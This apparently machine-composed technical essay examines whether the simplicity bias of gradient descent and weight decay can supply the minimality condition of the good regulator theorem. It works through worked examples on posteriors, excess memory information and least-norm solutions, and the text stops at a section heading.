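# The simplicity bias of gradient descent and the minimality condition of the good regulator theorem

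## The good regulator theorem and its simplicity condition

The good regulator theorem is a result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. It is usually stated as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that receives information about a system and chooses actions that affect an outcome, such as an airport control tower, a brain or a piece of software. Conant and Ashby (1970), who introduced the theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, took it to mean that anyone who designs a complex regulator must build a model, and that a brain must form models of its surroundings to keep its owner alive.

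The theorem has since entered discussions of artificial intelligence. A neural network trained to act well in some environment is a regulator too, but the theorem does not directly imply that the network must contain a model of that environment. The theorem applies only to regulators that are optimal and also as simple as possible, and nobody selects neural networks for being as simple as possible. Gradient descent, the procedure used to train them, does favour simple solutions in some senses of "simple". Whether that tendency can substitute for the theorem's simplicity condition depends on what the condition is. Conant and Ashby's version is very weak, and later versions of the theorem use stronger ones.

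### The 1970 theorem

The system S takes one of several states, with fixed probabilities p(S). The regulator R takes an action with probabilities p(R|S), which may depend on the state. The state and action determine the outcome Z = ψ(R, S), where ψ is a fixed function. In one of Conant and Ashby's illustrations, S is the traffic around an airport, R is what happens in the control tower, and Z covers everything that may result, good and bad.

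For Conant and Ashby, success means that the outcome varies as little as possible. They measure variation by Shannon entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), summed over all outcomes. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record which outcome occurred. It is 0 for a certain outcome, 1 for a fair coin, and log₂ n for n equally likely outcomes. A regulator is optimal if its p(R|S) minimizes H(Z) in the given setting.

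Most of the proof is a lemma showing that under an optimal regulator, each state of the system leads to a single outcome. Suppose instead that in some state s the regulator sometimes takes an action r₁ that leads to z₁ and sometimes an action r₂ that leads to a different outcome z₂. Let z₁ be at least as probable as z₂ overall, counting all states. Moving a small probability δ from the pair (r₂, s) to the pair (r₁, s) raises p(z₁) by δ, lowers p(z₂) by δ and leaves the probability of every other outcome unchanged. As δ increases, the entropy changes at the rate log₂[(p(z₂) − δ)/(p(z₁) + δ)], which is negative for any δ above zero because the numerator is smaller than the denominator. The move therefore lowers the entropy, so the original regulator was not optimal.

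Under the lemma, a regulator can still randomise, but only between actions that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby's last step removes this randomness. For each state, they set p(R|S) to 1 for one of the actions in use and to 0 for the others. This leaves H(Z) unchanged and makes R a function of S. They call the result the simplest optimal regulator, and the function from S to R is their "model".

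To illustrate the last step, let S be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, let R be any whole number from 0 to 5, and let Z = (S + R) mod 3, the remainder after dividing S + R by 3. A regulator that does nothing (R = 0 always) leaves Z equal to S, so Z has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of entropy. A regulator that sets R = 0 when S = 0, R = 2 when S = 1 and R = 1 when S = 2 keeps Z at 0, so Z has zero entropy.

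Suppose that this regulator instead tosses a coin between actions 0 and 1 whenever S is 0. Z is then 0 with probability 5/6 and 1 with probability 1/6, so its entropy is 0.65 bits, and the lemma rules this regulator out. But adding 3 to an action never changes the remainder, so r and r + 3 are interchangeable. A regulator that tosses a coin between actions 0 and 3 still holds Z at 0 and is therefore optimal. Only the simplicity condition rules it out.

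The condition forbids nothing more than that. It has no bearing on the length of a program, the number of parts in a machine or the size of its memory. In the example, eight deterministic regulators hold Z at 0, since each of the three states allows a choice of two actions, and all eight count as simplest. A regulator with a hopelessly intricate rule for turning states into actions would pass as well, so long as it never tossed a coin without need. (Holding Z at 1 or at 2 would serve equally well here. That breaks an assumption which Conant and Ashby made to shorten their proof, that all optimal regulators yield the same distribution of outcomes, but the lemma holds for each optimal regulator separately and survives.)

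Conant and Ashby acknowledged this restriction, writing that some optimal regulators are not models but that "the ones which are not are all unnecessarily complex". In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) conclude that the theorem does not establish the claim in the 1970 paper's title, because it covers only some good regulators. In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) notes another criticism, that the 1970 paper defines "model" and "goodness" loosely.

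### Regulators with partial information

The complaint about "model" has substance, because the regulator in the 1970 proof receives S itself, so a device that merely copies its input to its output counts as a model of the system. The proof's setup also excludes regulators with incomplete information, which in practice are nearly all regulators. In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021) tried to fix both defects. In his version, the regulator receives data X that are only statistically related to S. The information X provides about S is contained in the posterior P(S|X = x), the probability distribution over states of the system given what the regulator has observed.

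Wentworth also replaced entropy with expected utility. A function u assigns a value to each outcome, and the optimal regulator maximizes the average value. Low entropy only means that the outcome is predictable. A commenter under the post described a town whose streets tend to fill with garbage whatever anyone does. A regulator that does nothing gets garbage every time, so it may count as optimal in the 1970 sense. Wentworth replied that attaching extra coin flips to the bad outcomes can turn a utility problem into an entropy problem, though he conceded that the original proof does not work with this construction.

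After an observation x, the regulator's problem is to choose action probabilities P(r|x) that maximise

Σ u(z) P(z|r, s) P(r|x) P(s|x),

summed over all actions, states and outcomes. Apart from the regulator's own choice, x enters this expression only through the posterior P(s|x). Two observations with the same posterior therefore pose the same problem, and any solution for one is a solution for the other. Where several solutions exist, an optimal regulator might still use one of them after x and another after x′. Wentworth counts that as unnecessary complexity. Without it, the regulator's behaviour is a function of the posterior alone.

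This requirement differs from the one in the 1970 proof, as the mod 3 example shows. Suppose the regulator receives both S and the result C of a coin toss, so that X = (S, C). Because the coin is unrelated to S, the posterior is the same for heads and tails. Suppose also that the regulator takes the lower of its two interchangeable actions after heads and the higher one after tails. This regulator is optimal, and it adds no randomness of its own because X determines the action. Yet it acts differently on two inputs that have the same posterior.

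Wentworth left open whether the result also holds when the aim is to minimise entropy. Alfred Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, proved that it does. This case is harder because minimising entropy separately for each observation does not necessarily minimise it overall. In the mod 3 example, a regulator that always takes action 0 makes the outcome perfectly predictable given the state, but the overall entropy is still the full 1.585 bits.

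Harwood avoids this by varying the regulator's response to a single observation x₀ and holding everything else fixed. Suppose that after x₀ the regulator takes action a with probability q and action b with probability 1 − q. The distribution of outcomes is then the mixture q·Qₐ + (1 − q)·Q_b, where Qₐ is the distribution that would result from always taking a after x₀, and Q_b from always taking b. Entropy is concave, meaning that a mixture has at least the average entropy of its parts, and strictly more if the parts differ. So if Qₐ and Q_b differ, one of them has lower entropy than every mixture of the two. Randomising can therefore be optimal only if Qₐ and Q_b are identical, and in that case the ban on needless randomness rules it out.

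Similar reasoning applies to two observations that share a posterior but lead to different actions. If the actions produce different distributions of outcomes, the regulator could lower the entropy by using one of them for both observations. If they produce the same distribution, using two different actions is unnecessary. Harwood's proof also allows some randomness in how Z depends on S and R, and it does not assume, as Conant and Ashby do, that the distribution of outcomes is unique.

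Harwood stresses that the results constrain the relation between a regulator's inputs and its actions, and require nothing of its internal structure beyond compatibility with that relation. A printed table that lists one action for every possible observation would satisfy them if its entries agree wherever the posteriors agree, even though a table computes no probabilities. Another theorem is therefore needed to conclude that a network contains a model.

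### Memory and the two-stage theorem

Wentworth supplies one in the second half of his post by making information arrive in two parts. The regulator first receives X and stores something about it in an internal variable M, its memory. It then receives new data Y and must choose its action using only M and Y, because X is no longer available. Y is independent of the system's state and determines which task the regulator faces, that is, how action and state combine to produce the outcome.

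Wentworth lists four conditions. First, the regulator maximizes expected utility. Second, information arrives in more than one portion, so the regulator has to keep some of it until decision time. Third, storage is penalized, so M holds only as much information as optimal action requires. Fourth, the set of tasks is sufficiently rich that for any two values of X with different posteriors, the optimal choice of action differs for at least one value of Y. Under these conditions, M is equivalent to the posterior: M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S|X = x) = P(S|X = x′).

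The proof has two halves, which use different conditions. The first uses richness to show that M must differ between observations with different posteriors. Some task calls for different actions after two such observations, so the optimal strategies differ, where a strategy is the regulator's action probabilities for every possible Y. The regulator computes its strategy from M, so M must differ too. The second half uses the requirement of least information to show that M must be the same for observations with the same posterior. These observations pose the same problem under every task, so one strategy is optimal after both, and a memory that distinguished them would hold information the regulator has no use for. Wentworth assumes a unique optimal strategy to keep the argument short. If several actions can tie, richness has to mean that some task has no action that is optimal under both posteriors.

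Optimality and rich tasks thus guarantee that the memory contains at least the posterior, and adding the simplicity condition guarantees that it contains nothing else.

In this setting, the regulator from the earlier example receives S (0, 1 or 2 with equal probability) and the coin toss C, and stores something in M. Later it receives one of two questions, "Was S equal to 0?" or "Was S equal to 1?", and earns a point for a correct answer. If only the question about 0 came up, the memory could merge states 1 and 2 and would need just 0.918 bits. Neither question separates all three states by itself, but the two together do, so the memory must hold the full 1.585 bits about S. Storing C as well would increase this to 2.585 bits without changing the answers.

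In this example the data always determine S. When they leave S uncertain, the tasks must distinguish between different probabilities. A yes-or-no question about S with equal stakes has the same best answer whether the probability that S = 0 is 0.6 or 0.7. To make the regulator keep these cases apart, some task must have a different best action in each, such as the offer of a bet that gains 0.35 points if S was 0 and loses 0.65 otherwise, which is worth taking at 0.7 but not at 0.6. Richness is therefore a demanding assumption about the tasks whenever posteriors can be close together.

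"Equivalent" also has a limited meaning, because the theorem determines which observations share a memory state but not how those states are encoded. A commenter under Wentworth's post pointed out that the memory states alone do not reveal the probabilities, since quite different systems can lead to the same M. Recovering the posterior requires both the memory and the strategy that acts on it, so it is more accurate to attribute the posterior to the whole regulator than to M alone.

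*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a reply to Wentworth, argues that the regulator theorems are just corollaries of the fact that the posterior is a minimal sufficient statistic, the smallest summary of the data that loses nothing relevant to the outcome. The reply adds that for a fixed utility function it is enough to model the utility that a policy yields, which may require much less than modeling outcomes. Wentworth endorsed this view of the 1970 theorem entirely and of his own version "at least somewhat". The point about utility explains why the two-stage theorem needs varied tasks, since a regulator that only ever faces one task can store a recommended action and discard the rest.

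### Three meanings of "simplest"

The proofs above use three separate conditions under the one name of simplicity.

- **No needless randomness.** The regulator does not randomise between actions that lead to the same result. This is Conant and Ashby's condition.
- **No needless variation.** The regulator behaves in the same way after any two inputs that have the same posterior. The partial-information theorems need this.
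- **Minimal memory.** M holds no more information about the observations than optimal action requires. The two-stage theorem needs this.

A regulator can meet both conditions on behaviour and still store unnecessary information. For example, a regulator that records C but never uses it acts the same way as one that discards C. Minimal memory rules out needless variation, because an action computed from M and Y cannot depend on anything that M omits. It still allows needless randomness, because a regulator could store only the posterior and then choose randomly between actions 0 and 3.

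Minimal memory is the only simplicity condition that concerns what is inside the regulator, so it is the one that matters for claims about the internals of neural networks. A memory can fail this condition by a measurable number of bits. Some theorems do not require minimal memory. Virgo and colleagues need no simplicity condition for their notion of a model, and Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, derives belief-like memory from low regret, a small average shortfall from the best possible performance.

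Another objection, from a commenter under Harwood's post, is that thermostats, and control theory as a whole, fall outside the theorem's scope because its diagrams contain no arrow from the outcome Z back to R. A room thermostat needs such an arrow because it senses the room's temperature, which is Z.

Conant and Ashby anticipated this case. They held that a regulator of this type still receives information about disturbances, but only late and through the system, and that it can never reduce the entropy of the outcome to zero. The other reply is to unroll the loop in time. Each moment gets its own copy of every variable, and the temperature at one moment becomes an input to the thermostat at the next, so the diagram no longer contains a loop. Virgo and colleagues draw the exchange between an agent and its environment this way. Unrolling is legitimate, but it adds little for a simple thermostat,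 because the "model" that the 1970 theorem then yields is the thermostat's own rule for switching the heating on and off. Wentworth himself calls the theorem trivial for feedback control. Unrolling is more useful for a regulator that must carry information from early steps to late ones, because such a regulator has the two-stage form.

### How training picks a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training starts from random parameters and uses a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training data. Gradient descent finds the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest, then takes a step in the opposite direction: w ← w − η∇L(w), where w is all the parameters, L is the loss and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method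 in practice, estimates that direction from one training example or a small batch at a time, so each step requires less computation but is noisier.

Weight decay shrinks every parameter a little at each training step. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) traces its use for better generalisation to Krogh and Hertz, who proposed adding to the loss a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared parameters, the gradient gains a term λw, and each step of plain gradient descent subtracts an extra ηλw, where η is the learning rate. In Adam, a popular method that rescales the step for each parameter, adding the penalty has a different effect from shrinking the parameters directly, because the rescaling weakens the penalty on parameters with large gradients. A variant, AdamW, therefore applies the shrinkage separately. *The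 Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.1 as a typical value for large language models. At a learning rate of 0.0003, this shrinks every parameter by 0.003 per cent per step.

Implicit bias needs no such addition. Networks often have far more parameters than training examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the result as a high-dimensional set of parameter settings that all fit the data perfectly, from which training selects one. *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (2025) defines implicit bias as the optimiser's inherent tendency towards certain of these solutions.

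The simplest case has two parameters and one requirement, w₁ + w₂ = 2. The settings (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) all satisfy it. Gradient descent on the squared error changes both parameters by equal amounts at every step, so from (0, 0) it arrives at (1, 1), even though every solution has zero loss. From (2, 0) it would not move, so the bias depends on the starting point as well as the procedure.

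When several networks fit the training data equally well, the training procedure determines which one is selected. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, describe a common strategy for explaining why large networks do well on new data, which is to suppose that the procedure selects the simplest network that fits. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) likewise calls a preference for low complexity a "popular hypothesis".

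To apply the two-stage theorem to a network that reads a sequence, let X be the early part of the input, M the internal state that the network carries forward, and Y the later input. Wentworth also accepts a reading in which X is the training data and M is the parameters. The setup does not guarantee that a trained network meets the minimal-memory condition, because the loss depends only on the network's outputs. Two networks with identical outputs therefore have the same loss, even if only one of them stores the coin toss C in memory. Once the outputs no longer depend on C, the gradient of the loss has no term that would remove C from memory.

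Weight decay penalizes the size of parameters, not the number of bits in M. Halving the weight that carries C into memory halves C's amplitude there, but C can still be read perfectly unless noise obscures it. Training also seldom reaches the exact optimum that the theorem assumes.

Soon after Wentworth published the theorem, a reader sketched in the comments how it might apply to a large network. The reader suggested that, during training, the part of the network that stores early information will come to hold "all and only the relevant information". Wentworth thought this was basically correct, provided the parts of the network were matched carefully to the theorem's variables. Good performance on a wide range of tasks supports the claim that this part holds all the relevant information. Holding only relevant information is the minimality condition, which in a trained network would have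 to come from implicit bias, weight decay or some limit on the memory itself.

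## Which measure of simplicity the theorem needs

Researchers usually say that training is biased toward short descriptions or small parameters. The two-stage theorem requires a memory that holds as few bits about past observations as optimal action allows. All three properties are called simplicity, but they belong to different objects, and a network can be simple by one measure but not by another.

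### Description length, parameter norm and information content

The description length of a function f is the number of bits needed to specify it in a stated code. If the code is a programming language, the length of the shortest program that computes f is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(f). The choice of language changes this length by only a bounded amount. *Information vs Dimension* (2024) gives the standard result that switching from a universal machine to any other machine V can shorten descriptions by at most a constant, which depends on V but not on the object described.

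For a single finite object, that constant can outweigh everything else in the comparison. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that any probability distribution yields a code with shorter descriptions for likelier outcomes, so any preference can be described as a preference for simplicity. In their example, a learner knows that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, with all arithmetic modulo 19. The functions f(x) = x and f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) both fit, but the first gives f(0) = 0 and the second gives f(0) = 9. The first is shorter in ordinary notation, but the second is shorter in a language that has a one-letter name for it.

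A network also has its own description length, the number of bits needed to write down its parameters at some finite precision. Two networks that compute the same function f can have different description lengths, but K(f) is the same for both because it depends only on f.

The parameter norm, ‖w‖ = √(Σ wᵢ²), is a property of a parameter setting, and two settings that compute the same function can have different norms. For example, suppose a ReLU unit, which outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise, has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1. Changing the weights to 10 and 0.1 doesn't change the function, but it raises the squared norm from 2 to 100.01. A function's norm can therefore only be defined indirectly, as the smallest norm of any parameter setting that computes it.

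That smallest norm is closely related to description length. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) studies looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly, with every weight restricted to multiples of a fixed step δ. For these networks, the smallest possible sum of squared weights, in units of δ², approaches K(f)/log₂ K(f) as K(f) grows. The logarithm appears because a nonzero weight carries information mainly through its position, which takes a logarithmic number of bits to specify. This result holds at the global minimum of the norm, and the paper leaves open whether training reaches it. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) relates a different norm to the size of the smallest logic circuit that approximates a function. That link is looser, because minimising the norm guarantees only a circuit no larger than the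 square of the smallest possible size.

Information content is the mutual information between observations and memory, I(X;M) = H(M) − H(M|X). If the memory is a deterministic function of X, H(M|X) is zero and the information content is H(M). It depends on both the memory variable and the distribution of inputs. A memory that copies two input bits holds 2 bits if both are fair coin tosses, but only 1 bit if the second is always 0, even though the weights are the same. Relabelling the memory states does not change the information content, so it does not depend on the choice of language, as description length does.

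Measuring memory by I(X;M) raises a problem when the memory consists of real numbers. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) considers deterministic networks with strictly increasing activation functions, such as tanh. For continuous inputs, I(X;M) is infinite. For discrete inputs, it equals H(X) for practically every parameter setting, because two different inputs always produce slightly different internal states. By this measure, every such network stores a complete copy of its input, and training could not make the memory smaller.

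The measure becomes useful once noise or rounding makes nearby states indistinguishable. Goldfeld and colleagues add random noise to the output of each hidden unit. In their test on handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 left the average number of errors at 50, the same as without noise. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) instead uses networks with low-precision units, for which the measure can be calculated exactly. The result depends on the resolution, and *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) notes that rounding coarse enough to put every state in one bin gives an estimate of zero. It also notes that results from different estimators are not comparable. A figure for information content therefore means little unless the input distribution and resolution are stated with it.

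The length of a rule's description doesn't determine how much information the rule stores. Let X be 20 fair bits. A rule that copies X into memory has a very short program and stores 20 bits. A rule that looks up a single bit in a random table, with one entry for each of the 2²⁰ possible inputs, stores at most 1 bit, but its program is about a million bits long. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* makes a similar point about communication, that a source with only two possible messages has at most 1 bit of entropy, however complex the messages are. *The Extremum Stack as Optimal Memory for Rate-Independent Sequence Models* (2026) proves that a particular summary of the past is minimal by both measures for a certain class of sequence models. It proves the two bounds separately and notes that neither implies the other.

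The two measures agree on average if description length is applied to the contents of the memory and not to the network. *Information vs Dimension* shows that, for a computable distribution, the average Kolmogorov complexity of the outcomes equals their entropy up to an additive constant. A training rule that penalized the code length of what the network stores would therefore penalize information content. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty of this kind to the loss of a network that learns to imitate an expert. Plain gradient descent and weight decay include no such penalty.

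### Which measure bears on which condition

The ban on needless randomness requires none of the three measures. A deterministic network meets it because the same input always leads to the same action. If a network outputs probabilities and a separate step draws an action from them, the system can randomise needlessly, but the probabilities are enough to check whether it does.

The ban on needless variation concerns the input-output function, and K(f) measures the complexity of that same function. A rule that responds to an irrelevant coin toss usually takes longer to state than one that ignores it, so a bias towards short descriptions should help, but it does not guarantee a rule without needless variation. A variant of the earlier mod 3 example shows this. The outcome is again Z = (S + R) mod 3, with actions from 0 to 5. Suppose that the regulator observes X, the roll of a fair die numbered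 0 to 5, and that S is the remainder after dividing X by 3. The rule R = 5 − X is optimal because it holds Z at 2. However, the observations 1 and 4 both mean that S = 1, and the rule responds to them with different actions, 4 and 1. The rule R = 2 − S avoids this variation, but it is longer in ordinary arithmetic because it has to compute the remainder first.

Minimal memory is a condition on a network's internals, which K(f) does not measure. Two networks that compute the same function have the same K(f) and the same smallest possible norm, even if they keep different information in memory. The description length and norm of the particular networks can differ, but they measure the parameters that write to memory and read from it, not the number of bits that pass through it.

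Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, make explicit how far a short description of the parameters limits information. They call the part of a network that turns inputs into internal representations the encoder, φ, and write X and Z for all the training inputs and their representations. In their decomposition,

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Z|φ) + I(X;φ).

The last term measures how much the encoder depends on the training inputs, and is at most the expected description length of the parameters. The description length does not limit the other term, I(X;Z|φ), which is the information a given encoder passes on about its inputs. For example, an encoder that copies its input takes very few bits to describe but passes on all the information in it.

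Description length is still a suitable measure on one reading of the two-stage theorem, where X is the training data and M is the parameters. By the argument of Yang and colleagues, the parameters then cannot hold more bits about the training data than their expected description length, so a short description implies a small memory. But this memory is what the network has learned over its whole training, whereas the usual claim is that a network tracks the current state of its environment while it acts.

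*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) derives bounds that link the information in a network's weights to the information in its activations, for representations that include noise. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (2019) gives a reason to doubt that the activations are minimal even when the weights are: the last layer of an image classifier often retains enough information to reconstruct the image, although the task requires only the label. The paper therefore bounds a weaker quantity, "effective" information, which is the information the network uses for its task rather than all that a decoder could extract. A network that stored an irrelevant coin toss and never used it could still do well on that measure, but it would store one bit more than the minimal-memory condition allows.

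### What minimal memory adds

The size of such a failure follows from the chain rule for mutual information. The derivation below and the examples after it are original reasoning from the definitions, not published results.

Let T be the posterior, regarded as a function of X. If the regulator is optimal and its tasks are rich, T can be recovered from M. Adding T to M then contributes nothing new, so

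I(X;M) = I(X;M,T) = I(X;T) + I(X;M|T) = H(T) + I(X;M|T).

In the last step, I(X;T) equals H(T) because T is a function of X. The remaining term, I(X;M|T), is the excess information. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when observations with the same posterior lead to the same memory state, or to the same distribution of states if storage is random.

The minimality condition therefore only rules out memories that hold more than the posterior, since every memory good enough for all the tasks already determines the posterior. *Sufficient Statistics* defines a necessary statistic as one that can be computed from any sufficient statistic, and the posterior is necessary in this sense. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) similarly concludes that any representation that can be updated step by step and suffices for prediction must be at least as fine as the posterior.

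A raw copy of the input also counts as "at least as fine". A recording of everything a regulator has observed determines the posterior, in the sense that someone with enough time and the right statistical model could work it out, but few people would call a recording a model. The recording's excess information is H(X) − H(T), the largest possible. Without some limit on the excess, the theorem does not distinguish a regulator that has worked out the state of its surroundings from one that has kept its raw data and will work out that state later.

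The limit on the excess need not be exactly zero. Suppose the excess is at most 0.1 bits and X includes a fair coin toss unrelated to the posterior. Anyone who inspects the memory still has at least 0.9 bits of uncertainty about the toss and can guess it correctly at most 68 per cent of the time. If the excess is 3 bits, each posterior corresponds on average to the equivalent of eight equally likely memory states instead of one. Even then, the memory is far from a copy of X. If X contains 1,000 irrelevant fair bits, at least 997 bits of uncertainty about them remain.

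The excess is an average over inputs, so it can be small even if the memory stores a lot of irrelevant information in rare cases. For example, a memory that stores all 1,000 irrelevant bits when the first ten are zeros, and none otherwise, has an excess of slightly less than 1 bit.

Near-optimal performance is a more serious complication. If the memory has lost part of the posterior, the identity becomes

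I(X;M) − H(T) = I(X;M|T) − H(T|M),

where H(T|M) is the information about the posterior that the memory lacks. Deficits and excesses can then cancel. A memory that has lost one bit of the posterior and kept one bit of irrelevant detail has exactly the minimal size. Its total information content therefore shows nothing about minimality until some other test has established that the posterior is there.

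Li and colleagues also test "sufficiency first, minimality second" and arrive at a very similar identity, but they ask which past events a network must remember to imitate one particular expert. In their main example, a robot sees which side of an object to grasp and which slot to place it in, and then has to wait. It needs 2 bits of memory until the grasp, 1 bit until the placement and none afterwards. If the slot is displayed again before the placement, the robot need not remember it during the wait. The two-stage theorem excludes this possibility by making the later input Y independent of the system's state. H(T) overstates the memory needed by a network whose later inputs repeat some of the earlier ones.

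They also show how easily a measurement can miss part of the memory. In one task that required 2 bits, a discretised readout of a standard recurrent network measured only 1.06 bits, because the network also carried information forward in a part of its state that the readout missed. The robot could also store information in its own posture. When the theorem is applied, M has to include every route by which early observations can affect later actions.

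### Two examples with two bits

Let X consist of two independent fair bits, B₁ and B₂, and let the later task be to name S.

In the first example, S is a noisy copy of B₁ that agrees with it 90 per cent of the time. The posterior probability that S = 1 is 0.9 or 0.1, depending only on B₁, so the minimal memory has 1 bit. A copy of X has 2 bits, and the excess bit is B₂. The connections that carry B₂ into memory serve no purpose, and deleting them simplifies the network by all three measures, since it shortens the network's description, lowers its norm and removes the excess information.

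In the second example, S is the parity of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. The posterior is now certain, but it still takes two equally likely values, so the figures are still 1 bit for the minimal memory and 2 for a copy. This time both input bits are relevant, and the network has to compute the parity at some point. Two ReLU units are enough, since the parity equals ReLU(B₁ + B₂) − 2·ReLU(B₁ + B₂ − 1), and the same two units can go before or after the memory. A network can also store the sum B₁ + B₂ and finish the calculation later.

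| What the memory stores | Memory units | Information content | Excess information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parity | 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The sum (0, 1 or 2) | 1 | 1.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Both bits | 2 | 2 bits | 1 bit |

All three networks give the same answers. As programs, they consist of the same few operations in different orders, so their description lengths are almost equal.

The contrast grows with more bits. If S is the parity of 1,000 fair bits, a regulator that stores them all has 999 bits of excess information. But a program that computes the parity and then stores it is about as long as one that stores the bits and then computes the parity, so a preference for short programs gives no reason to expect one over the other.

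The parameter norm is somewhat more sensitive to how much information the network stores. A network that stores 1,000 separate bits needs connections to carry each of them into memory and out again. Weight decay penalises those connections, so it favours doing the computation before storing the result. But one connection can carry many bits. A network that stores the sum of the 1,000 bits needs only one memory unit, just like a network that stores their parity, yet the sum contains about 6 bits of information, 5 of them excess.

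### When early computation saves parameters

A defender of description length can reply that the parity examples involve only one task. The theorem assumes a rich set of tasks. If many of them depend on the same posterior, a network that computes it once can be much smaller than one that computes it separately for each task.

Suppose that computing the posterior takes 100 parameters and that each of 20 tasks takes another 10 to turn the posterior into an action. A network that computes the posterior before storing it needs 100 + 20 × 10 = 300 parameters. If it stores the raw observations and each task has its own copy of the calculation, it needs 20 × 110 = 2,200. A preference for short descriptions or low norms now favours the first design. Once the posterior is in memory, no later computation reads the raw observations, so the connections that carry them are as useless as those for B₂ in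 the first example, and weight decay can shrink them.

This is a good argument for computing the posterior only once, but a weaker one for computing it before the information enters memory. A third design stores the raw observations, computes the posterior once after reading them back, and passes the result to all 20 tasks. It also needs about 300 parameters, apart from any extra connections for the larger memory, yet it retains all the excess information. A late calculation is especially easy to share in a recurrent network, which applies the same weights at every time step.

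Reuse therefore favours minimal memory mainly where the network's structure prevents tasks from sharing calculations after the memory is read, for example when separate parts of the network read the memory directly and cannot use one another's results. Reuse also saves less when the tasks have little in common. If each task depends on a different, easily computed feature of the observations, there may be no shared calculation worth doing earlier.

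### The missing theorem

A similar confusion of measures is central to a recent dispute about why large networks do well on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that many explanations rely on the word "simplicity" where a theorem is needed but missing.

Classical learning theory has such a theorem, based on the capacity of a class of models, which is roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary data. If the capacity is low and there are enough training examples, the error on new data will probably be close to the error on the training data, whichever model from the class the training procedure picks. The models need not be simple, since a small class of complicated functions also has low capacity. The class of sine curves sin(αx) has infinite capacity, even though it has only one adjustable parameter.

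Large neural networks fall outside this theory, since they can fit even randomly assigned labels almost perfectly. Newer explanations define the "simplest" network that fits the data as one that has a low norm, is smooth or has low Kolmogorov complexity, and they present the preference for it as an instance of Occam's razor. But these are properties of single models, not of classes of models. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects any of them to success on new data as the classical theory does for capacity. They think that calling the preference Occam's razor hides a substantial assumption, that the models with this property are the right ones for the data.

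Musat derives a bound on the error rate of any network that fits n training examples perfectly. It is roughly N log₂ N divided by n, where N is the network's norm in the units described earlier. The bound is useful only if a network with a small norm fits the data, which depends on the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues make this objection to an earlier family of bounds based on compression. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a more general result about an idealised predictor that gives shorter programs more weight and has access to all the background information available to an observer. Another predictor can outperform it only to the extent that the other predictor's code contains further information about the data. However, no computer can run the idealised predictor, and whether trained networks approximate it is an empirical question.

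The good regulator argument is stronger in one respect, because the two-stage theorem supplies the step that Sterkenburg and colleagues find missing, from the simplicity of an individual model to the desired conclusion. Given optimal action and rich tasks, a regulator with minimal memory stores only the posterior. The proof does not assume that the world is simple.

The argument starts from the premise that training favours simple networks, applies the theorem about simple regulators, and concludes that trained networks hold only the posterior. But "simple" means having a short description or a small norm in the premise, and using few bits of memory in the theorem. Without a result connecting these measures, the argument relies only on the shared word, much as Sterkenburg and colleagues describe.

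Closing this gap would require bounding a well-performing network's excess information by a quantity that training keeps small. Description length cannot provide such a bound without further assumptions, because the program that stores 1,000 bits before computing their parity is short but has 999 bits of excess information. A bound based on the norm has to assume some noise or rounding in the memory, since otherwise even the weakest connection transmits its signal in full.

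## What is proved about gradient descent and weight decay

Mathematicians have proved a good deal about which solution training selects when many fit the data. In most of these results, training approaches a fitting solution for which some norm is small. The norm depends on the loss, the architecture and the optimiser, and in some problems training minimises no norm. The papers do not discuss regulators, so the conclusions about memory below are this report's own inferences from their theorems.

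### Least norm in linear regression

In linear regression, the output w·x is a weighted sum of the inputs. With squared error and more parameters than examples, gradient descent from w = 0 converges to the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) cites this as a known result. It holds because every update adds a linear combination of the training inputs to w, so w, which starts at 0, is always such a combination. Any two solutions give the same outputs on the training inputs, so their difference is perpendicular to all of those inputs, and therefore to the solution that gradient descent reaches. By Pythagoras' theorem, every other solution has a larger norm.

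The earlier example, w₁ + w₂ = 2, corresponds to a single training example with inputs (1, 1) and target 2. Suppose the first input is relevant and the second is a coin toss, coded as 1 or −1. The rule that ignores the coin is (2, 0), but the least-norm solution is (1, 1), which outputs 0 instead of 2 when the coin comes up −1. A second training example, with inputs (1, −1) and target 2, leaves (2, 0) as the only solution. So the least-norm bias spreads a network's weight over all inputs that happen to agree with the target, even irrelevant ones, and only more data can correct this.

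The same argument shows that gradient descent from any other starting point reaches the solution nearest to that point. If a random start has nonzero weight along a direction orthogonal to every training input, gradient descent doesn't change that weight.

### Maximum margin in classification

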